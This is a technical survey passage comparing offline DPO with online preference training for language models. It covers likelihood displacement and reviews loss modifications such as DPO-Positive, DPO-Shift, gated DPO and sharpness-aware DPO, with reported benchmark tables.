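Longer training eventually stops improving a policy because the policy increasingly fits errors in its substitute for human judgement, a problem called over-optimisation. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates first rose and then fell under both methods. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies at the same KL divergence instead of the same number of steps. The online policies generally won more often at a given divergence, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue. The online method had this advantage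 even though Tang and colleagues tuned the offline method more, trying several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for it but only one setting for the online method.

Two policies at the same point on these curves have the same KL divergence, but they can differ greatly in how many rare answers they have lost. If a policy drops an answer that had a probability of 1% and rescales the rest, the divergence rises by only 0.01.

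### Five possible reasons for the gap

Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations. One was data coverage, the idea that an online policy benefits from training on a wide range of responses, from its earliest attempts to its latest. They saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. After shuffling, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came much closer to the online result. Mild shuffling did not reduce performance, so the responses can be slightly out of date.

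Another possible explanation for online training's advantage is **response quality**, since offline datasets may contain worse responses. To test this, researchers trained a model offline on pairs in which both responses came from the final online policy, which had a high win rate. This improved the starting model only slightly. One possible reason is that training can widen the gap in likelihood between two good responses without making either more likely.

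The third explanation is **classification accuracy**, the idea that preference models may be better than policies at telling which of two responses is better. Preference models ranked 70–90% of the training pairs correctly, compared with at most about 70% for offline policies that ranked responses by their log-ratios. But a policy's accuracy did not predict the quality of its responses. Online policies ranked fewer than half of the dataset's pairs correctly and still produced better responses than offline policies, which ranked 60–70% correctly.

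Changes in the responses' probabilities help explain this mismatch. Every policy lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the dataset, and the offline policies lowered it most. They improved their rankings by lowering the log-probability of the rejected responses even more. Razin and colleagues later analysed this effect, known as likelihood displacement. Tang and colleagues note that Tajwar and colleagues had reported milder cases.

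The online policies had trained on those chosen responses only during the earlier supervised fine-tuning, not as part of the pairs in preference training. Some of the drop in the responses' probability may be harmless, because raising the probability of better responses must lower that of others. An average over all chosen responses also can't show whether rare ones lost more probability than common ones. The measurement is therefore good evidence of displacement under offline training, but only indirect evidence about unlikely acceptable responses.

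The fourth explanation is the **contrastive loss**, which makes the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Tang and colleagues replaced it with supervised training on the better response. Online training still did better than offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, but training on the shuffled online pairs now worked about as well as the online run.

The order of the pairs mattered mainly when the loss pushed responses down, as the squeezing effect would predict. After shuffling, the loss may push down responses early in training that only a much later policy would have generated, and that are still very unlikely under the current policy. Tang and colleagues did not test this mechanism, so other effects of the contrastive loss could also be responsible.

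The last explanation is **model size**. Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters still did better with online training, although the gap shrank slowly as model size increased. On two of three tasks, the shuffling also hurt larger policies less.

A final test varied the source of the offline pairs. Training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Pairs that combined a response from an intermediate online policy with one from the final online policy worked poorly, even though the two responses contrasted clearly. For offline training, closeness to the starting model mattered more than contrast or quality.

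### How fresh the responses need to be

Tajwar and colleagues (2024) measured how much training on old responses hurts performance by varying how many responses the policy generated before training on them. Each update used 64 responses. If the policy generated 256 at once, the last of the four updates used responses from a policy three updates old.

When the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, training on samples from a more recent policy led to faster improvement. When it favoured responses of average length, the age of the samples made little difference. The differences were largest when 95% of the responses in the preference data were also shortened, so that they overlapped little with the reference model's own. On-policy sampling therefore helped most when training had to move the policy far from the reference model.

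The effect of reusing samples depended on the training method. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to PPO's limit on how far probabilities can move. Supervised training on the best of several samples improved with a second update per sample but got worse with many more. These experiments measured length and reward, and did not test whether good answers of other kinds disappeared.

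In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues compared degrees of freshness in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote all the responses, but in offline training it wrote them before the first update. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
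| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, new copy every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

Semi-online training gave most of the benefit of fully online training. It reached 58.9% on Math500 even when responses came from a copy of the model that was refreshed only every 100 updates. This agrees with the finding that mild shuffling does no harm.

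The same model wrote the offline responses, so unfamiliar text can't explain the gap between offline and online DPO. The gap may come partly from additional information, because a reward model or a program that checks answers scored the new responses, and online training could learn from judgements that the offline data did not contain. Lanchantin and colleagues reported only accuracy and win rates, which can't show whether online DPO preserved rare answers better.

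### Safety and programming

Xu and colleagues (2024) reported some of the largest differences between DPO and PPO. For their safety experiment, they first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions. They then trained it on SafeRLHF, whose pairs have separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The safer response was the chosen one, unless both were safe, in which case the more helpful one was. Helpfulness scores in the table are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset:

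| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

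On-policy sampling matters less than the gap between 55.4% and 99.5% suggests. Starting from a better model and removing pairs whose responses had the same safety label raised DPO's safety rate to 95.8% without any new responses. But this also removed the pairs that taught the model which of two safe responses was more helpful, and helpfulness fell sharply. A similar filter later helped Razin and colleagues' models refuse unsafe requests.

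Iterative DPO trained the model on its own responses, which a reward model labelled in each round. The resulting model was as safe as the one trained with PPO but much less helpful, so new responses alone were not enough for DPO to match PPO on helpfulness.

The results were more extreme on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama generated 1,000 programs per problem, and the examples in the problem statement were used to select ten for the hidden tests. It solved 15.2% of problems after supervised fine-tuning, 0.0% after DPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 22.4% after PPO.

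Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a model on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one pass the model often wrote meaningless code. Catastrophic displacement could be the cause, since a correct program and an incorrect one for the same problem can share most of their text. But they did not measure the probability of correct programs, so the cause remains uncertain.

PPO's rewards here came from running the programs against test cases, so its success also doesn't show that resampling helps when the reward model is trained on the same preference pairs. Iterative DPO used test results for its labels too, but it did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

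On-policy training could also make models worse. In a separate measurement on CodeContests, the fine-tuned model solved 12.0% of problems within 1,000 attempts. PPO with a batch size of 64 lowered this to 7.7%. Normalised advantages, larger batches and a gradually updated reference model then raised it to 21.4%. On APPS, another programming benchmark, the smallest Code Llama solved 30.0% of introductory problems after supervised fine-tuning alone and 29.4% after PPO.

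Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO improved mathematics accuracy about as much as GRPO, which suggests that the poor performance of iterative DPO was not due to a general limit of the DPO loss. They used different tasks and generated new responses more often than in the iterative DPO experiments, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show which change improved DPO's performance.

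### When another source works better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the better source depends on the model and on its previous training. They trained several models with DPO in two rounds, using either the model's own responses or existing responses from UltraFeedback in each round. PairRM, a model that compares responses, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

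| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama, which had already gone through extensive instruction training, always gained more from its own responses than from off-policy pairs. Zephyr started from a fine-tuned model without preference training. It gained more from off-policy pairs at first, but after one round of training on them it gained more from its own responses. The differences for Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, were too slight to conclude much from.

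Sun and colleagues propose that a weak model first needs varied responses to learn what judges prefer, and that a stronger one benefits more from high-quality responses. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama. Llama's responses were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied.

In the first round, training on Llama's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as training on Zephyr's own, while the UltraFeedback responses raised it by 12.7. In a second round, after training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points, Llama's added 8.6, and more UltraFeedback responses added only 3.0. How well another model's responses work can therefore depend on what the trained model has already learned.

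They also suggest a practical test, in which a developer uses the preference model to compare the policy's responses with the off-policy ones and trains on whichever source wins more often. The test predicted the better source for most models, but it failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's responses then won 58% of the comparisons, yet the off-policy pairs led to a larger gain. These results are all win rates, so they don't show which source suppressed fewer good answers.

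Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, place more weight on the quality of the chosen response. They gave each prompt five responses, which a reward model had ranked from best to worst. They then trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented fine-tuned model, on different combinations. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7% before DPO, and afterwards as follows:

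| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

Lowering the quality of the chosen response reduced performance far more than raising the quality of the rejected one. In another test, widening the quality gap within each pair while keeping the chosen responses identical added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

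This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that good responses made poor offline data. But in that experiment, both responses in each pair came from one policy, which had moved far from the starting model. Pan and colleagues combined responses from several sources, used DPO instead of IPO and trained a much larger model. Response quality seems to help only if training on the pairs also makes the chosen response, or at least similar responses, more likely.

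Pan and colleagues also mixed in pairs whose rejected responses came from the policy. When the chosen responses were good, a 10% share of these pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen responses were poor, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Increasing the share to 20% gave no further improvement in either case.

They then tried the extreme case, in which the chosen responses stayed fixed and the current policy generated every rejected one. On UltraFeedback, this reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. They prove that the two methods are nearly equivalent when $\beta$ is small.

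This happens because updates that lower the probability of a policy's own samples cancel on average if every sample has equal weight. Suppose the policy gives the answer "lemon juice" a probability of 0.70 and each update has a step size of 1. When the policy samples "lemon juice", the update lowers that answer's logit by 0.30. When it samples another answer, the update raises the logit of "lemon juice" by 0.70. The average change is $0.70 \times (-0.30) + 0.30 \times 0.70 = 0$, and the same holds for every other answer.

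Such pushes therefore cause no squeezing on average, although individual batches can still shift probability. This holds only if the policy writes the rejected responses and they are used without any selection. If a judge picks the worst of several samples, bad answers receive more of the pushes, and the pushes no longer cancel out. Pan and colleagues measured only benchmark scores, not whether rare answers kept their probability.

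### Pairs from other models in current training

Many developers still use preference pairs generated by other models. One justification is the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues (2025), that the relative difference in quality within a pair drives improvement. If so, even weak responses can improve a stronger model, as long as the rejected responses are weaker still. Developers can create such pairs by taking the chosen response from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model.

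Pan and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. Even training on pairs of the two worst responses raised the win rate on UltraFeedback from 12.7% to 25.8%. A difference in quality between the two responses can therefore be enough for some improvement, but higher-quality chosen responses allow a larger one.

Olmo 3, an open family of models from late 2025, uses delta learning in the DPO stage that precedes reinforcement learning. This order lets a model learn from other models' text before it trains on its own samples. Sun and colleagues describe similar recipes that start with off-policy pairs and switch to on-policy ones, and the results for Zephyr support that order.

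Karouzos and colleagues found that the DPO stage of the Olmo 3 Instruct models reduced the variety of responses. A training recipe that is a good choice for task performance may therefore still suppress rare answers.

A test in several languages found a smaller advantage from training a model on its own responses. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on its own responses in seven languages. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen response and the one closest to two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected response.

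They then repeated the training with responses from aya-3B, a smaller model. With multilingual training, the average gain on a suite of language tasks fell from about 0.4 points to 0.2, based on their reported scores. But in Danish, aya-3B's responses led to a larger gain, 1.7 points instead of 1.1.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the responses matters more than their quality. The experiment doesn't establish this, because aya-3B has a third as many parameters as the other model and probably wrote worse responses. A fair test would compare responses of equal quality from both models. The differences in task scores are also small, and they don't show whether training preserves rare answers.

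On Danish tasks, their offline DPO improved scores by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. They suspect that online training amplified errors in the reward model. They tested one language with only 16 samples per prompt, and describe the result as suggestive. Still, it shows that the large gains from online training on chat benchmarks need not carry over to other tasks.

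Another reason to train offline is that repeated sampling can be expensive for an agent that researches questions on the web, since each attempt may need many searches. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes such an agent, trained with DPO instead of online reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned model made several attempts at each task. The developers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, then removed pairs with tied scores, which left about 21,000 pairs. All the attempts came from the model that DPO started from, as in the original DPO recipe.

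### Why new samples help when the labels are old

It is surprising when on-policy training outperforms DPO even though its reward model was trained only on the same preference pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a reward model on the pairs can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy cannot restore it.

They prove that online and offline training have the same optimum if optimisation is exact and the reward model and policy can express the same reward functions. With a reference model, the policy must also be able to express that optimum, which the one-parameter policy of Gopalan and colleagues could not do. The result holds for any number of pairs and any coverage, so the difference seen in practice must arise because at least one of these assumptions fails.

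Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning over DPO to a generation-verification gap, which exists when good responses are easier to recognise than to write. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes a few simple rules, while solving one can require a long search. A reward model may therefore learn a simple rule from a limited number of preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches all policies that fit the pairs, including many that fit them for the wrong reasons.

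A reward model could help a rare answer that no judge has compared. If the preference pairs teach it that coating apple slices in a suitable liquid keeps them from browning, it may give diluted honey a high score even if honey appears in no pair. Under DPO, honey's implicit reward is a side effect of updates on other answers. However, the policy still has to sample honey before the reward model can help it.

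Swamy and colleagues studied summarisation with the Pythia models, using DPO for both online and offline training. They found more support for this explanation than for its rivals. Better regularisation towards the reference model, a computational benefit of on-policy sampling, and the wider range of data available for training a reward model did not seem to be sufficient explanations on their own. They acknowledge that these factors are hard to rule out completely.

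The higher accuracy of Tang and colleagues' preference models fits this account, although those models processed both responses together, which may have given them an advantage over policies that score each response separately. The shuffling experiment is harder to explain this way, because the offline policy trained on pairs containing the same responses as the online run, labelled by the same preference model, and still did worse on most datasets.

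Timing is a plausible second cause. When an online policy becomes more likely to produce a bad response, it soon samples that response, and the judge marks it down. In a shuffled dataset, the correction may come before the problem arises or long after. A correction that comes too early is also more likely to cause squeezing, because the response still has a low probability under the policy. That would explain why shuffling mattered less when the loss did not push any responses down.

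The theorem from Swamy and colleagues does not rule this out, because it concerns exact optimisation, where individual updates leave no side effects. A good judge and well-timed corrections probably both contribute. Timing may matter more for unlikely but acceptable responses, since training on even an accurate label can do harm if it lowers the probability of a response that the policy would not yet have written.

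## Remedies that change the loss

A developer with only a fixed set of pairs cannot control when each correction occurs, but can change its strength. A DPO update moves the parameters along $g_c - g_r$, the difference between the gradients of the chosen and the rejected response, multiplied by the pair's weight. Most remedies change the balance between these two gradients, and a few act on the whole distribution. Their designers mainly wanted to stop the chosen response from losing probability, which doesn't guarantee that responses outside the pair will keep theirs.

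### Holding up the chosen response

Pal and colleagues proposed an early fix, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r) - \lambda \max(0,\, -h_\theta(x,y_c))\big)\Big)\Big]$$

DPO-Positive is identical to DPO while the chosen response stays above its reference probability. Below that point, its penalty raises the coefficient on the chosen response's gradient $g_c$ from 1 to $1 + \lambda$. The penalty also raises the pair's weight, which multiplies the gradients of both responses. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 5$, and the chosen and rejected responses have lost 4 and 10 in log-probability relative to the reference. The weight is then 0.35 under DPO and 0.80 under DPO-Positive. As a result,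 the upward push on the chosen response is about 14 times as strong under DPO-Positive, and the downward push on the rejected response is more than twice as strong.

A simpler fix adds the loss from supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, divided it by the response's length $|y_c|$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}\right]$$

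The added push on the chosen response doesn't shrink as the pair's weight falls. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a 100-token response, the total push up is 1.2 times the push down at the start, when the weight is 0.5. This ratio rises to 2 when the weight reaches 0.1 and to 11 at 0.01. The term therefore matters most late in training, when DPO's own updates have almost stopped. It adds almost no computation, because DPO already needs the chosen response's log-probability.

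Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, then paired correct solutions with wrong ones. After one round, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.8% with DPO alone and to 73.1% with the added term. The term also raised the log-probability of the chosen solutions, which fell under DPO alone. Supervised training on the same solutions before DPO led to only 60.3%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends the combined loss for reasoning tasks.

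Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, justify the supervised term theoretically. They look for a policy that does well even under a reward model that fits the labels but gives the policy low scores. Under mild conditions, this problem reduces to minimising the DPO loss plus a supervised loss. They also note that changing $\beta$ only rescales each pair's gradient, while the supervised term changes its direction. Their guarantee compares the policy's average reward with that of policies the data cover well, so a policy can meet it while giving only one of several good answers.

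The benefit seems to depend on the task. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained three chat models on UltraFeedback and measured their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
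| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |

Both remedies did worse than plain DPO on every model, perhaps because the supervised term teaches imitation. Pang and colleagues' chosen solutions were mostly correct answers by the model itself, whereas UltraFeedback's chosen responses come from other models and may be worse than what Llama already writes. The 4.1% warrants some caution because it probably depends heavily on the training settings. On the older AlpacaEval 1, Im and colleagues report win rates of 76.4% in one table and 93.5% in another for the same method on the same model.

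### Trading the gap for the chosen response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, hold up the chosen response indirectly, by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a number $f$ slightly below one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_c) - f\, \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The update then follows $g_c - f g_r$. Yang and colleagues compare one such step with one DPO step from the same model. To first order, the chosen response's log-probability ends up higher by an amount proportional to

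$$(1 - f)\; g_c \cdot g_r$$

The inner product $g_c \cdot g_r$ is positive when lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one, as happens when the two are similar. It was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs in a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, so a smaller $f$ helps the chosen response on most pairs.

The drawback is that the step usually separates the two responses less than DPO would. A second formula predicts this when one of its terms has a particular sign, which it had for 81.7% of the pairs. In the experiments, lowering $f$ from 0.95 to 0.5 made the chosen responses more likely but steadily reduced how often the policy ranked test pairs correctly. Raising $f$ to 1.05, which strengthens the push down, soon made the model produce unreadable text.

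On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10, Llama 3-8B got 6.51 with DPO, 6.12 with $f = 0.5$ and 6.74 with $f = 0.9$. It got 6.44 with $f = 0.95$, so differences of this size are partly noise. The effect on the chosen test responses was much clearer. Their perplexity was 4.5 with $f = 0.95$ and 19.0 with DPO, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of 22% and 5%. Yang and colleagues tracked only the two responses in each pair, so these results don't show which responses lost the probability that the chosen ones gained.

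### Who pays for the chosen response's gain

Suppose a judge prefers lemon juice to sunlight, and the model starts with the four answers from earlier. Each trained policy in this table makes the odds of lemon juice against sunlight ten times as large as before, so all three have the same DPO loss, 0.585 at $\beta = 0.1$. The last column gives the supervised loss, $-\log \pi(\text{lemon juice})$:

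| Policy | Lemon juice (chosen) | Salt water | Honey | Sunlight (rejected) | Supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 20% | 6% | 4% | 0.36 |
| Chosen answer falls | 35% | 49.8% | 15% | 0.2% | 1.05 |
| Chosen answer stays level | 70% | 22.8% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.36 |
| Chosen answer rises | 95% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.05 |

DPO-Positive rules out the policy in which lemon juice falls to 35%, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two because its penalty is zero for both. The supervised loss is lowest for the policy with 95% lemon juice, where honey has lost five sixths of its probability. If judges rate honey as highly as lemon juice, the KL-regularised optimum keeps the ratio of honey to lemon juice at about 1 to 12. In the policy with 95% lemon juice, the ratio is 1 to 92.

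Ranking these policies by the probability of the chosen answer would reverse their ranking by the probability of honey. Keeping the chosen answer's probability high stops it from shifting to a worse answer, but doesn't reserve any probability for other good answers. If the chosen answer gains more probability than the rejected one loses, all the other answers together must lose the difference.

Liu and colleagues' own example leads to the same result. The reference model assigns a probability of 45% to a response with reward 1, 45% to a response with reward 0.5, and 10% to a worthless third response. The data contain one comparison, in which the best response wins. DPO may move half of the probability to the worthless response, while adding the supervised term moves all of it to the best one. In both cases, the response with reward 0.5 ends with zero probability. The supervised term also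 doesn't depend on the third response's reward, so it would have removed that response even if it were excellent.

In a real network, the supervised term also raises the probability of responses that resemble the chosen one. When Pang and colleagues trained only on correct solutions, the log-probability of wrong solutions rose almost as much as that of correct ones. The supervised term would therefore probably make a new wording of the lemon juice advice more likely, but it might not do the same for an answer that gives different advice.

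### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

A push down does the most collateral damage when the rejected response is already very unlikely, because of the squeezing effect. One can therefore weaken the push only in those cases. *Gradient-Gated DPO*, by Mouiche and Bahi, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate $g$ between zero and one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_c) - g\, h_\theta(x,y_r)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

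Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities under the current policy. The gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 20%, 0.5 at 10% and 0.08 at 5%. A second version sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and uses a threshold of 0.005. That gate never falls below 0.44. Training treats the gate as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the policy can't learn to lower its loss by changing the gate.

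The update follows $g_c - g\, g_r$, which resembles DPO-Shift with a separate $f$ for every pair. But the gate also slows the decline of the pair's weight. Suppose the rejected response has lost 30 in log-probability, the chosen one hasn't changed, $\beta = 0.1$ and $g = 0.1$. Under DPO, the weight has fallen to 0.047, so both pushes have that strength. With the gate, the weight is still 0.43, so the push up has a strength of 0.43 and the push down 0.043. At that point the gate has hardly weakened the push down, but it has made the push up nine times stronger. This remedy therefore works partly by increasing the upward push on the chosen response.

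Mouiche and Bahi also measured text outside the pair. They trained Pythia-410M on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and tracked the change in average log-probability:

| Method | Increase in the gap | Chosen | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated by average token probability | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
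| Gated by the least likely tokens | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Cal-DPO adds terms that pull the two log-ratios towards fixed targets, $+5$ and $-5$ in these runs. DPO-Shift barely improved on DPO here, despite its clear effect in Llama 3-8B. Weaker training does not seem to be the only reason the gate helps, although the gap grew less than under DPO. IPO, which has a finite target for the gap, reached the same gap as the first gated version, but unrelated text lost more than five times as much log-probability under IPO.

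The unrelated text includes scrambled words and other kinds of text that Ren and Sutherland tracked. A drop in its probability is a sign of collateral suppression, but does no harm in itself. Rephrasings of the chosen responses would have been a better test, and the evaluation set included some, but *Gradient-Gated DPO* doesn't report their results separately. The gate probably protects acceptable alternatives better than the supervised term does, though nobody has tested this directly.

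Chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, although DPO alone had hardly lowered their probability in LLaMA-7B. The gate adds less than 5% to training time, but it requires choosing a suitable threshold. In Pythia-410M, after longer supervised fine-tuning, a threshold of 0.03 hardly activated the gate, and the chosen responses lost 5.4. There is little evidence about response quality. Judges preferred the gated models 52% to 69% of the time on 30 prompts, but they were asked to pick the response closer in meaning to a reference answer, and many responses from both kinds of model were repetitive loops.

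Bounded-DPO, from *Rethinking DPO*, limits how much pushing a rejected response down can reduce the loss. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. With equal parts of each, the rejected response's log-ratio in the loss can't fall below $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. Relative to the pair's weight, the push down is halved at the start of training and cut by 99% once the response is a hundred times less likely than under the reference model. This protects against pushing a response down very far, but it doesn't account for whether the response was already unlikely when training began. The gate does, which makes it better suited to responses written by other models.

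Neither method accounts for how good the rejected response was. Maximum a posteriori preference optimisation, which Lan (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, weights the rejected response using reward scores. In one of Lan's examples, the chosen response scores 0.95 out of 1 and the rejected one 0.91, yet ordinary DPO separates them as if one were right and the other wrong. Using these scores could directly protect acceptable responses that narrowly lost. Lan reports improvements on chat benchmarks, but those can't show whether the method protects such responses.

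### Damping the steepest directions

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) change how the optimiser takes its steps but keep the preference pairs and their weights the same. Their analysis uses the same fixed-feature model as Ren and Sutherland's.

Pushing a response down changes the logits, which in turn changes the next push. Luo and colleagues split the push into separate directions in the space of logits. Each direction has a curvature $\kappa$, which measures how fast the gradient changes along it. One small step multiplies the part of the push in that direction by

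$$1 + \eta'\,\kappa$$

where $\eta'$ is the step size. The push therefore grows fastest where the curvature is highest. With the four answers about apples, the direction with the highest curvature, 0.33, raises lemon juice and lowers everything else, mainly salt water. The direction with the lowest, 0.046, mostly trades honey against sunlight. When training pushes sunlight down, the component that feeds the most likely answer thus grows about seven times as fast as the one that separates honey from sunlight. This is the squeezing effect described in terms of curvature.

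Sharpness-aware minimisation, a method from supervised learning, first moves the parameters a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss most. It computes the gradient there, then applies it to the original parameters. For a push down, this changes the factor to

$$1 + \eta'\,(\kappa - \tilde\rho\,\kappa^2)$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is proportional to $\rho$. The correction grows with the square of the curvature. With $\tilde\rho = 1$, it removes 33% of the growth in the steepest direction of the apple example and under 5% in the flattest. The sign matters, because a perturbation in the opposite direction would speed up the squeezing. In DPO the ordinary version has the right sign for both pushes, since the rejected response already enters the loss with a minus sign.

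The full method nearly doubles training time. Luo and colleagues therefore perturb only the output layer $W$, which holds 1.8% of the parameters in Mistral-7B, and leave the remaining parameters $\theta$ in place:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\left(W + \rho\, \frac{\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\lVert \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \rVert},\; \theta\right)$$

This adds 2–3% to training time. It raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH from 56.4% to 60.5%. Mistral-7B rose from 19.0% to 23.1% on Arena-Hard, but its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 13.1% to 13.9%. When $\rho$ was too large, Pythia did worse than with plain DPO.

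Luo and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B-IT to refuse unsafe requests, in a setting like that of Razin and colleagues. The refusal rate on the training prompts was 80.5% before training, 77.0% after DPO and 81.4% with the sharpness-aware version. Filtering out half of the pairs by CHES score gave 84.6%, and using both gave 93.2%. Changing the optimiser can therefore add to the benefit of better data, although DPO lowered the refusal rate far less here than in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

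In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method made the chosen responses more likely, slowed the fall of the rejected ones and stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability. That last effect should also help responses outside the pair, but Luo and colleagues measured this only in a three-class problem, not in a language model. When ordinary training pushed down one class, another class that was neither the target nor the most likely class also lost probability. The sharpness-aware version with the correct sign suppressed this effect. The theory also treats each push separately, so it doesn't cover how the two pushes of a DPO pair partly cancel.

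### Keeping the pair's total probability

Im and colleagues aim at responses outside the pair more directly. If the chosen and the rejected response together keep the same total probability, everything else must too. They first propose a penalty on any change in this total:

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)^2$$

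In the apple example, lemon juice and sunlight start with a total of 74%. If that total stays fixed and the odds between them become ten times as large, lemon juice rises to 73.6% and sunlight falls to 0.4%. Salt water and honey keep their combined 26%. Unlike the supervised term, the penalty would count the policy with 95% lemon juice as a departure. But it doesn't control how the 26% is divided, so honey could fall to 0.1% while salt water rose to 25.9%. This problem can't arise in the example Im and colleagues use to illustrate their method, because it has only one response outside the pair.

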